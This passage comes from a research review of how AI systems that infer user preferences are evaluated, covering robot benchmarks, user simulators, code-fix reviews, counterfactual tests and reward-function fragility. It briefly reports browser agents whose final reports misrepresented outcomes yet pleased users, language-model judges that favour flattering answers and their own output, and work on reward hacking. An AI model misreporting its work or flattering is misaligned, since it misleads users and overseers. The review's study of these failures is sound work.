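With movement and skill preferences, the robot nearly always completed the task but mostly didn't follow the preference. With profiles, its success rate fell sharply, probably because it didn't follow those preferences either. A profile changes which object has to end up where, so the preference is part of the end condition, and a robot that doesn't follow it fails the task. A robot that doesn't follow preferences can therefore have an almost perfect success rate or a very low one, depending on whether the designers included the preference in the end condition.

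The prompt stated most of the preferences, so these robots, much like a system given the true goal, had little to infer. Their low satisfaction scores are therefore evidence of poor execution rather than poor inference.

Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing inference. After training π0.5 on demonstrations, Li and colleagues replaced the separate statement of the preference in each prompt with context that implied it. For example, instead of asking the robot to pick up a mug by its handle, they might tell it that the mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch. Satisfaction was 82 percent with stated preferences and 43 percent with the rewritten prompts.

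This looks like a large inference gap, but the success rate also fell, from 85 to 44 percent, while satisfaction among completed jobs stayed at about 97 percent. The new wording may have confused the robot about the job itself. But wrong guesses about profiles would also lower the success rate, so we can't tell from the totals which happened. The two sets of tasks also weren't identical, and some of the rewritten prompts kept the key words.

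### The right answer, the wrong kind of help

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same separation for conversations. They gave 20 language models 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics tutoring, finance, customer service and travel, and paired the tasks with several simulated users. Each user has a card describing how she likes to be helped. The assistant never sees the card, so it has to rely on her messages. A need counts only if she has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. It scores 1 if the assistant meets it, 0.5 if the assistant partly meets it and 0 if the assistant doesn't.

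Researchers scored how well the assistant met users' needs in 4,594 coding conversations where the program passed its tests. In 43.8 percent of them, the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. For the user who wanted plain language, the figure was 67 percent. In one conversation, the program worked, but the assistant wrongly explained the step the user wanted to understand. Still, the models' average score for needs in coding was about 92 out of 100, so in most of these conversations the assistant probably missed only part of what the user asked for.

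In mathematics, some students wanted hints so that they could do the reasoning themselves. One tutor set up the whole problem for one of these students and left her only the final sum. She got the right answer, so checking the answer would not reveal that the tutor had done the part she wanted to attempt. In customer service, users who doubted themselves had the highest average task success of any group (79) but the lowest satisfaction of needs (37). They wanted the assistant to check a fact against their records, but it could complete their request without doing so.

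The travel tasks show both kinds of error. Their end condition requires the assistant to record a choice. One assistant postponed the choice, as the user preferred, and got full marks for needs but none for the task. Another recorded a rental car although the user had asked to keep it provisional, and got full marks for the task but none for needs. A third asked for confirmation before recording its choice and got full marks for both.

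The scores for needs depend on a language model's judgement, which is a weakness. Deng and colleagues mainly used GPT-6 Luna for grading, and it was also one of the 20 assistants. OpenAI's models took the top four places for needs, but not for task success. They may have deserved those places, but the paper cites research showing that models tend to favour their own output.

### Code that passes its tests

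In software, evaluators can compare an end condition, such as passing a set of tests, with the judgement of the people who maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade proposed fixes to real problems from open-source projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who had written each one (METR, 2026). The maintainers judged that roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

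Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human fixes that their projects had merged. They accepted only 68 percent. METR treated this as the baseline, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would get an adjusted score of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the automated scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' scores.

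Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which the tests didn't cover. Maintainers also looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what AI can do. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller comparison from seven months earlier, estimated that fixes that passed their tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average before anyone could merge them, about a third of the time the original maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

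A later benchmark, FrontierCode, includes the maintainers' standards in its test of whether the task was done. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means in their own projects. A fix scores zero if it fails any criterion they consider essential, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Even experts can accept work that doesn't do what it should. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 AI-written performance fixes that projects had already merged. Only 18 met the paper's standard for a real improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made performance worse.

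### When customers and the database disagree

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. Each person read what the customer wanted, talked to the assistant and then judged whether it had succeeded. They judged the assistant successful in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the database check and 67 percent of those that passed, so the check's result barely predicted their judgments.

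One possible explanation comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who examined 45 failed conversations between people and an assistant on τ-bench's shop tasks. They traced 62 percent of the failures to the person, who might have misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A customer who forgets to ask for the second half of an exchange may leave happy even though the database is wrong. An assistant can also pass the check without giving the customer what she wanted, as when it correctly refuses a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow.

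The participants were acting out wishes that someone else had written, so the database check compares the result with those written instructions. The participants may instead have judged the result by what they remembered asking for. Neither measure directly tests whether the assistant understood them.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Most of these benchmarks replace the customer with a language model that reads the instructions and writes the customer's messages. This model also has to imitate the way people talk, unlike the simulated users with programmed weights, which choose between routes by a formula.

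*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users that had 85 different profiles. Both groups planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,124 | 1,856 |
| Gave only positive feedback | 25% | 99.6% |
| Gave no feedback | 72% | 0.3% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 14% | 96% |
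| Average length of the user's turns, in tokens | 37 | 178 |
| Own satisfaction with the level of detail, 0–2 | 1.65 | 2.00 |

People talked to several companies' models, while the simulated users talked only to OpenAI's, so some of the difference in satisfaction may be due to the different assistants. But that can hardly explain why the simulated users almost always promised to follow the advice.

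Simulated users can behave in ways that make an assistant look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 simulators with the same assistant and found that it succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The simulators gave more information at once and pushed back less when something went wrong. Success rates also depend on the simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same assistant succeeded in between 67.0 and 75.9 percent of the shop tasks.

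Seshadri and colleagues also had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of the shop tasks. They grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels and averaged the difference between the assistant's success rates with people and with simulated users. The average difference for Americans was 15.1 points. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant also succeeded less often with the second group.

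The size of these differences is uncertain. The hardest level consists of tasks that the assistant failed in all five attempts with a simulated user. With Americans, it succeeded in 31 percent of attempts at this level. But the assistant would complete some of these tasks on a sixth attempt with the simulated user, so part of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. The difference between dialects is harder to explain this way, because both groups drew from the same 18 tasks.

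The best results for simulators come from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on mathematics problems or documents with nine assistants and rated the assistants. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulator also received a profile of the person it was imitating, covering traits such as message length and feedback style.

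These correlations are between averages for 27 groups of conversations, so they show that simulators can help compare assistants, not that they can predict what one person will think. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point out of ten 42 percent of the time. Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the person's real conversation about the same task, and an evaluator won't have that conversation for a new user. Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this in a small experiment, some habits became more human, but the overall resemblance got worse.

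### Why evaluators use them anyway

The evaluator knows a simulated user's goal exactly, and the simulated user can repeat a task with no memory of the last attempt. This let Deng and colleagues give the same problem to several simulated users and 20 assistants, which would be very expensive with people. Dou and colleagues report that their simulations cost less than 3 percent as much as human evaluation. Knowing the goal also lets evaluators run the supplied-goal control, and large samples let them measure small gaps.

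However, the simulators' habits can bias that control. A simulated customer who volunteers her order number, reasons and preferences in the first message leaves the assistant little to infer, so its own inferences will be right more often than they would be with a real customer, and the gap will be too small. An audit may not catch this. Deng and colleagues judged an average of 95.7 percent of their simulated conversations valid in five of the six domains, but they checked whether the simulator kept to its card and the facts of the task, not whether a person would have behaved that way.

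Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The supplied-goal control could be extended to people in the same way. Participants who receive written instructions also have a known goal, so an evaluator can run both conditions with them on the smaller set and check whether the gap is wider than it was with simulators.

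## Asking what would be chosen in changed situations

The coffee robot with w = 10 makes mistakes only where the path around the laptop is long. It makes none in Kitchen 1, so an evaluator has to change the kitchen or ask about a different one to find them. Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for at least four tests of this kind.

| Test | Example in the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Ask the user about hypothetical options | "If the way round were 8.5 units long, would you still want the robot to take it?" |
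| Ask the system what it would do in a new situation | Describe Kitchen 2 to the robot and ask for its route |
| Let the system act on the inferred preference in an altered environment | Put the robot in Kitchen 2, let it plan with its own w, and score the route |
| Change one detail of the input | Add a second over the laptop to a route and check that the inferred reward falls by 3 |

The evaluator uses the user's answers as the standard and compares the system with them in the other tests. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another.

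### Two questions about coffee

The user's preference for B over C means w is above 2, and her preference for D over E means it is below 3.5. The evaluator can give any robot the same two choices. The robot with w = 1.9 fails because it chooses C, the robot with w = 10 fails because it chooses E, and the robot with w = 2.5 passes.

An ordinary held-out test uses whatever choices the user made, which might all come from Kitchen 1. Here the evaluator asks about the two choices that matter. Asking about A and B as well would add nothing, because B beats A whenever w is above 1.5.

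A robot that passes is right in these two kitchens but may be wrong in others. Suppose the direct route is three units long and takes the robot over the laptop for two seconds, while the detour is 8.5 units long. For the user, the direct route has a penalty of 9 and the detour 8.5, so she wants the detour. The robot with w = 2.5 calculates a penalty of only 8 for the direct route, so it goes that way.

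The same kitchen is a good one to ask the user about. If she wants the detour, w is above 2.75, which halves the remaining range. Ten questions like this would narrow the range from 1.5 to about 0.0015 if she never made a mistake. But with β = 1 she would choose the 8.5-unit detour only 62 percent of the time, because the two routes are almost equally good to her. As the questions try to distinguish closer values of w, her answers get less reliable, though a wrong answer also does less harm.

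### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues generalise this to what they call a "driver's test", a short set of questions that an evaluator can write once and give to any robot. They define approximate alignment as follows. A policy π is ε-value aligned in an environment if, for every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

V\*(s) is the most reward the user could get from state s onwards, and V^π(s) is what she gets if the robot takes over there. The regret, V\*(s) − V^π(s), is at most ε wherever the robot starts, including states it would rarely reach. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

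A reward function passes the exact test only if every policy that is best under it is also best for the user. w = 2 fails because B and C then score the same, so the robot might take either. A reward function that is zero everywhere fails for the same reason, although it fits any behaviour the user could show. With more features, each question rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the weights that pass are in the remaining region. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to drop redundant questions, such as the one about A and B.

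They consider four things an evaluator might be able to ask the robot for:

| Question | Answers needed with k features |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 |
| Its reward for individual states | At most k |
| Its long-run values for states and actions | At most k(d + 1), where d is the most states that one action can lead to |
| Which of two courses of behaviour it prefers | Few, since random questions shrink the set of possible weights exponentially |

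The evaluator can use rewards and long-run values to solve for the weights, then check them against the inequalities. With preferences, the evaluator can test the inequalities directly. Reading the weights is quickest, but it does not always help a person predict what the robot will do. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that people may understand every weight and still be unable to turn them into a plan.

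According to the main theorem, an evaluator can efficiently verify exact alignment with any of the four kinds of question if two assumptions hold. The robot must be rational, always taking the best action by its own reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of features the robot shares with the human. If the robot isn't rational, its answers may not match its actions. For example, a robot with every weight reversed and a planner that always picks the worst option would report badly wrong weights but still carry the coffee perfectly.

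If the evaluator can only watch what the robot does, no finite number of observations can verify exact alignment, because a robot that acts at random might happen to act well every time. A robot that takes the right route 90 percent of the time, independently on each trip, has an 81 percent chance of passing a two-trip test and a 12 percent chance of passing a twenty-trip test.

Brown and colleagues tried the tests in grid worlds. In one, the robot gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each ordinary cell and 50 for each cell of water. Two preference questions are enough to check any rational robot there. In random grids with 50 misaligned robots, asking for weights or preferences produced no errors, as the theorem implies. Tests that relied on the robot's actions sometimes passed a misaligned robot. One of these tests, which checked every state where a bad action would lose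 many points, needed more questions as the grid grew, although the preference had not become more complicated.

In a driving simulator, the evaluator did not know the reward function and had to build the test from a simulated user's answers. The best tests were 100 percent accurate, and one of them kept only six of the 100 questions the user had answered. In a pilot study with real human preferences, the best accuracy was 72 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, because the researchers aimed for an even mix of aligned and misaligned reward functions. They supplied the preferences themselves and counted a reward function as aligned if the driving it produced looked reasonable, a procedure they call unjustified.

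Another of their theorems is that two specially built environments are enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. The evaluator first rescales the user's rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In every other state, the robot can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. Suppose a state is worth 0.7 to the user. In one environment the gamble succeeds with probability 0.695, so the robot should stay. In the other it succeeds with probability 0.705, so the robot should gamble. A robot that chooses correctly in both must value the state within 0.005 of the user's value. If it passes in every state and γ is 0.99, its regret in any environment with those states and rewards is at most 1, out of a possible total reward of 100.

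The test has only two questions, but each requires a complete policy, so with 1,000 states the robot has to give almost 2,000 answers. The evaluator also has to know how much the user values every state, and to build a world in which the robot can jump from any state to the best or worst one. The theorem is still useful for showing that a few well-designed situations can settle questions that no number of ordinary ones would.

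### Choosing which situations to use

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines a standard for robots that have to act in altered environments. An inferred reward function is ε-transferable if the optimal policy under it stays close to the user's best policy in every environment in a given set. The estimate w = 300 transfers to any kitchen with a short detour, but not to one with a long detour.

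Demonstrations in a single environment usually leave part of the reward function undetermined, however many the learner collects, but demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can determine it. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where a simulated expert demonstrates a task. With 100 random mazes available, picking the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The learner often picked mazes with no reachable goal. These are informative because an expert who wanders at random in one shows that no reachable cell is worth more than another.

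They also tested the learned reward functions in 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. A reward function learned in one fixed environment did worse there than copying the expert's actions, with a worst-case loss of 0.18 against 0.15 in one set of experiments and 0.24 against 0.20 in another. Learning from several chosen environments reduced these losses to about 0.03 and 0.13. Some error can still remain if none of the available environments reveals a part of the reward function that matters in a new one, and more demonstrations do not help in that case.

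*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to comparisons. An earlier version of the method did well with simulated users on grid worlds and street maps, and the current one has now been tried with people. The system samples widely differing weights from the range it considers possible and works out what the robot should do under each. It then looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats this search in many imagined environments, moving the objects on a table or changing the surface of a road, and keeps the best question it finds. In the coffee example, once w is known to lie between 2 and 3.5, every remaining value predicts the same choices in Kitchens 1 and 2, so CRED would look for a new kitchen, such as the one with the 8.5-unit detour.

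In the study, 25 people from a university campus used three methods on two tasks, with six questions per task. In one task a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other it delivered food through streets. The table shows medians.

| | CRED | Random routes in random environments | Routes close to the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee: correlation with the known reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
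| Delivery: correlation with the known reward | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose", 1–7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's leads in correlation were statistically significant, except for its lead over random routes in the coffee task. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED, which suggests that its questions were easier to answer than those of the other methods. This matters because the most informative questions are often hard to answer.

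However, the researchers told participants what to prefer, so the study tests how well people can pass on a target. The target was also more precise than the instructions. Participants were told to avoid carrying coffee over electronics, while the known reward function gave each point on the path over electronics a weight of 2 and path length a weight of 1. Somebody who refused to cross a laptop, however long the detour, would have followed the instructions but might have lowered the score. Tung and colleagues compared only the reward functions and did not report regret, so we don't know how often a correlation of 0.97 led to the right route.

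### Training a new robot on the old inference

A system that learns from comparisons usually trains its robot and its reward function together. The robot acts, a person compares two segments of its behavior, the system updates the reward function, and the robot trains on the updated version. Researchers then typically report how well that robot performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward function and used it to train a new robot from scratch. The environment is the same, but the new robot gets into situations that the old one had learned to avoid.

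McKinney and colleagues used synthetic comparisons generated from a known reward. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, more practice between rounds of comparison made the original robots run better, but new robots trained with the resulting reward functions did worse. They suggest that nearly all the comparisons came to involve good running, so the reward function contained little information about how to get from stumbling to running.

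A second experiment has a simpler explanation. A robot earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, so it rarely visited the other, and the learned reward function's values there were mostly guesses. Sometimes these values were higher than any in the correct room. The original robot did well, but some new robots earned almost nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward functions removed these failures but hardly changed the original robots' performance.

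McKinney and colleagues argue that a method which fails this test has learned a policy, not a reward function. This is right for the robot in the wrong room, but a language model can also learn poorly from a correct reward function. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of outputs correctly. This happens when the reward model gives almost the same score to all the outputs the language model is likely to produce. Another language model may learn quickly from the same reward model if its likely outputs receive clearly different scores.

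An evaluator can often tell these failures apart by also scoring the new robot with the learned reward function. If the robot behaves badly but scores high, the reward function is wrong. If it behaves badly and scores low, the training failed, and the inference could still be right.

Later work has found the same weakness elsewhere and ways to reduce it. In *EvIL* (2024), new policies trained on reward functions learned from demonstrations did badly in four simulated robot tasks, and in one they got negative reward. Combining several reward models and resetting the policy during learning helped a great deal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to reward functions that a new method had corrected. New policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but the glucose policy got worse with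 much longer training. For this reason the paper recommends training only as long as the system did while correcting the reward function, which is sensible for someone who needs a working policy. An evaluator should treat the decline as a warning, because optimising what the user really wants for longer shouldn't make the result worse for her.

Retraining a large language model to test every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* trained each of several language models with 13 different reward models, and found that ranking accuracy predicted the results better when it accounted for how harmful each error was. This could help evaluators decide which reward models are worth testing this way.

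### Changing one detail

An evaluator can also test the reward function directly, without the robot. If the cup spends one more second over the laptop and nothing else changes, the reward should fall by 3. If only the laptop's colour changes, the reward should stay the same.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested a learned reward function in changed versions of a grid where a robot earns 1 point for covering a goal block. The function gave the right values in normal play. When they removed the goal from the picture, it gave a value close to 1, as if the robot had reached the goal. When they added a second goal and put the robot on one of them, it gave about 0. It had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal was visible, which works in normal play only because the robot hides the goal by standing on it.

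But this mistake did little harm in a grid with two goals. Policies that Michaud and colleagues trained on the faulty reward function performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because standing on a goal still scored slightly higher than standing anywhere else. The policies trained on the faulty reward would fail if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal, because the robot would go straight to it.

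They found something similar in Seaquest, an Atari game, where the learned reward function depended mostly on the score display. Without the display, the function's output became much noisier. Yet policies trained on this noisier reward earned 58 percent as much as policies trained on the true reward, compared with 41 percent with the display. Altering the input can therefore reveal what a reward function depends on, but the evaluator still needs to train a policy on the function to find out whether the dependence matters.

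With language, it is harder to change only one thing and to know what the right response would be. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote the altered answers back, so that both versions would have its stylistic quirks. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Reward models and language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. The language models used as judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

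Some of this disagreement is noise. When people are evenly split over a pair, the majority vote of three is close to a coin flip, and even a perfect model would disagree with it about half the time. But noise would not normally push disagreement above 50 percent, and the reward models exceeded that level for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement was lowest for lists, at about 15 percent, because people tended to like them too. A preference for a style is therefore not always an error, and a particular user may want jargon even if the majority doesn't.

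Newer tests vary this approach. *DynaCF* (2026) removes features such as formatting and wordiness from the preferred answer while keeping its content, then checks whether the reward model now prefers the other answer. If no valid rewrite exists, the sensitivity score is zero, so an untestable pair counts as perfectly stable. An evaluator should report those pairs separately. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests explanations of a reward model's choices. If the explanation is that one answer won because it gave an example, adding an example to the losing answer should raise its reward, and removing the example from the winner should lower it. Passing both checks is stronger evidence for the explanation than passing only one.

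### Wrong answers, missing features and different actions

Questions about imagined situations give a reliable standard only if people can predict their own choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that people's stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and what sounds acceptable, while their choices also depend on the circumstances. The coffee robot's user may endorse an 8.5-unit detour on a diagram but lose patience with it while waiting for her coffee. Evaluators can check by setting up a few of the imagined kitchens and comparing what she does with what she said.

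Asking users for choices rather than rules probably also helps. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. On average, their choices conveyed their preferences better than their instructions did. The user in the kitchen may find it easier to choose between two routes than to say how much extra length is acceptable to avoid one second over the laptop.

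A missing feature is harder to find, because the system can only design questions about features it represents. A robot that represents only length and laptop time can answer every question about those two correctly and still wake the user's child with its motor noise. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that a system can make systematic errors about a person's values if it ignores differences between its concepts and hers.

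Contradictory answers can be a clue that a feature is missing. Suppose one evening the user rejects a detour of only five units, because it passes the child's door, and sends the cup along a direct three-unit path that spends two seconds over the laptop. With only those two features, her choice implies that w is below 1, although her earlier choices put it above 2. If w is 3 and β is 1, she would make this choice by mistake less than 2 percent of the time. The evaluator can repeat the question on other evenings and, if her answer stays the same, ask her why. Brown and colleagues point to robots that detect when their features can't explain a person's input and ask what is missing. But if she never faces a choice that involves the noise, her answers won't contradict one another, and the evaluator won't know to ask about it.

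A system can also give good answers and then act differently. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models personas with particular values, inferred their preferences from their answers to direct questions, and then had them play strategic games. The inferred preferences did not consistently explain how the models played. A model with an environmentalist persona might express concern when asked, but not act on it when that would reduce its own payoff. Poor planning may explain part of the gap, because allowing for imperfect decisions made predictions of behaviour more accurate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from survey questions to detailed scenarios in which a language model has to choose.

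The robot's answer to even a detailed scenario predicts its actual route only if the same reward function and planner produce both the answer and the route. Putting the robot in Kitchen 2 with a cup of water and an old laptop takes longer than asking it about D and E, but it doesn't depend on that assumption.

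## Why the measures disagree

The measures can disagree, so an evaluator can't simply take the easiest one and infer the rest. Doing so would assume that a system that has correctly inferred what a user wants can predict her choices, that if it can predict them it can do the task the way she would have done it and so succeed, and that success will please her.

Each step is a reasonable bet, but each one can fail, and so can its converse:

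| Step | Counterexample | Counterexample to the converse |
|---|---|---|
| Right inference → predicted choices | The robot knows that w = 3 and predicts D, but the user takes E out of habit | A robot that wrongly puts w above 3.5 predicts E every time |
| Predicted choices → task success | The robot knows she would choose B, takes B and drops the cup | The robot takes C, which she would not have chosen, and nothing spills |
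| Task success → pleased user | The coffee arrives safely, but she wanted to carry it herself | She thanks the robot and leaves before coffee from a cracked cup reaches the laptop |

Even two fairly good measures can disagree. Suppose prediction accuracy and satisfaction each correlate at 0.7 with how well a system understands its users. The correlation between accuracy and satisfaction could then be anything from −0.02 to 1, because each also depends on things unrelated to understanding. Both measures can therefore be useful even when they disagree, but the disagreement needs an explanation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers measured the same episodes in two ways.

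### Faster help, less control

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) compares two systems that help a person steer a robot arm with joysticks. Both estimate from the person's movements which object she is reaching for. The "blend" system starts helping only when its confidence in one object is fairly high. The "policy" system helps from the start by moving in a direction that is useful for all the objects she might want.

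Ten people with experience in robotics used both the blend system and the policy system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the policy system (p = 0.006), moved the joysticks less, and noticed that they were faster. Yet on average they preferred the blend system, with a mean rating of 2.90 on a scale from 1 (blend) to 7 (policy).

Javdani and colleagues call this a trend towards blend. The standard deviation was 1.76, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.2. This includes the neutral score of 4, so the participants as a group may have had no preference. But the chain predicts a clear preference for the faster system, which the interval makes unlikely.

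The evidence on control is stronger. Participants felt more in control with blend than with the policy system (p = 0.007). One participant who had learned to work faster with the policy system still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". The difference was smaller when participants rated whether the robot did what they wanted.

Better inference would not necessarily have helped. For one participant who preferred blend, the researchers worked out what the policy system would have done if it had been given the correct target object. At times it would still have opposed the person's joystick input, apparently because the person wanted to reach the same object in a different way.

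In a second experiment, 22 people used a robot arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. This task was harder because the joystick controlled only two of the arm's six kinds of movement at a time. This time people ranked the policy system above blend (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control with it. Blend had low confidence in its prediction of which bite the person wanted 69 percent of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning. The policy system could turn the fork without first identifying which bite the person wanted.

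Participants also tried full autonomy, the fastest method, in which the robot chose the bite itself. With the other methods, participants named a bite in advance and the trial succeeded only if they got it. With full autonomy they named no bite, so getting a bite they didn't want could not lower the success rate. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, participants ranked direct control above full autonomy, although direct control was slower and took more effort. The difference in ranking was not statistically significant.

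Task difficulty may explain the reversal between the two experiments, as people may give up control more willingly when they need help. But the robots and participants also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured the feeling of control in more detail. Twenty-four people used a robot arm to grasp a can with five levels of assistance, from none to full, and rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw". With more assistance, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control. Path length and sense of control had a correlation of 0.52 across all five levels, probably because assistance reduced both rather than because people disliked short paths.

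People can also feel less in control without minding it. When participants could set the assistance with a dial, they kept it near the maximum in about 20 percent of grasps and turned it off in about 5 percent. In more than half of the grasps, the dial stayed near the middle, where it started, so this may reflect the default rather than a preference.

### Satisfied raters, failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with task success in 150 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A mostly automatic check of the database and other requirements determined whether the assistant had succeeded. Three people read every conversation and rated it from 1 to 7.

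The task failed about as often in highly rated conversations as in the full set. It failed in 23 of the 40 conversations with an average rating of at least 5 (57.5 percent) and in 86 of all 150 conversations (57.3 percent). Across all 150, the rank correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.15, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.01.

The raters were observing conversations in which language models with assigned personalities played the customers, so nobody had a real order to change. The raters saw the messages but not the assistant's actions in the database, and their instructions told them to rate how it felt to be served, not the mechanics. So the study tested whether people would detect an outcome they couldn't see and weren't supposed to judge, and they didn't. This is good evidence against releasing an assistant on the strength of such ratings, as Bodhwani and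 colleagues conclude. It is weaker evidence about real customers, since outside annotators in the Alexa study often disagreed with the users themselves.

Many of the conversations also came from assistants that the researchers had deliberately impaired. One version had to stop after six steps and never completed a task. Its messages read well until the conversation broke off, and its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12 versions.

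A language-model judge did better on a larger set of about 3,700 conversations. Of the conversations it accepted, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40.2 percent of all conversations in the set. But this judge had access to the database actions and the goal, and was instructed to consider policy and whether the assistant had solved the problem. The comparison doesn't show whether the evidence or the instructions led to the better result.

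Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at 50 of the mathematics conversations from SimulatorArena, each rated by the person who had worked with the tutor. Of the 31 conversations rated 8 or higher out of 10, 12 ended with a wrong answer. In one problem, 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times, which makes 330 passes. The tutor answered 165 and got 10 out of 10. A student who needs a tutor may not spot the tutor's mistake. The paper does not give the error rate for the lower-rated conversations, so we can't tell whether errors were less common in the highly rated ones.

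### When the user is right and the checker is wrong

In customer service and tutoring, the obvious explanation for the disagreement is that the raters missed a failure. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that user ratings and task checks disagreed in both directions. The study tested nine AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, such as ordering food or sending an email. A language model played 44 users. It rewrote each of 74 standard tasks in the words of four of them, answered the agent's questions and rated the result. A separate check compared the result with the original task.

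Even when the agent completed everything the check required, the simulated user rated it 5 out of 5 only 62.7 percent of the time and 3 or lower 25.9 percent of the time. With the original wording and no assigned personality, these figures were 84.1 and 9.5 percent.

The opposite disagreement was also common. In 56 percent of 800 failed runs of tasks that required an action, the simulated user believed the task was done. This fell to 27 percent after the evaluator showed the user what had changed on the website. This comparison isolates the effect of seeing the outcome better than GAUGE does, because the same simulated user judges each run twice.

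Some of the users who still thought the task was done may have been right. In one example, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user rated the result 5 out of 5. The check recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. Li and colleagues examined 343 runs of action tasks in which an agent scored lower than it had with the original wording. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the user asked it to. In the other 205, users were more satisfied when the agent's final report misrepresented the outcome (3.47 against 3.13).

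The original wording is rather like the control in which an evaluator supplies the true goal. Average task completion was 0.689 with the original wording and 0.441 with the users' own. Besides bad inference, this 25-point gap includes the requested stops, where the agent understood the user but the check applied the wrong goal. In most of the runs that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had said but still got something wrong, which could have been a misunderstanding or poor execution.

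The benchmark shows how the two measures can disagree, but these users were all simulated, so the percentages may be different for real users.

### A good score and a good teammate

Users can also disagree with a task score when they know exactly what the goal is. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. The team scores between 0 and 25 points. Siu, Peña and colleagues (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025) had 241 people play four games with each of two bots from a pool of eight, and rate each bot as a teammate.

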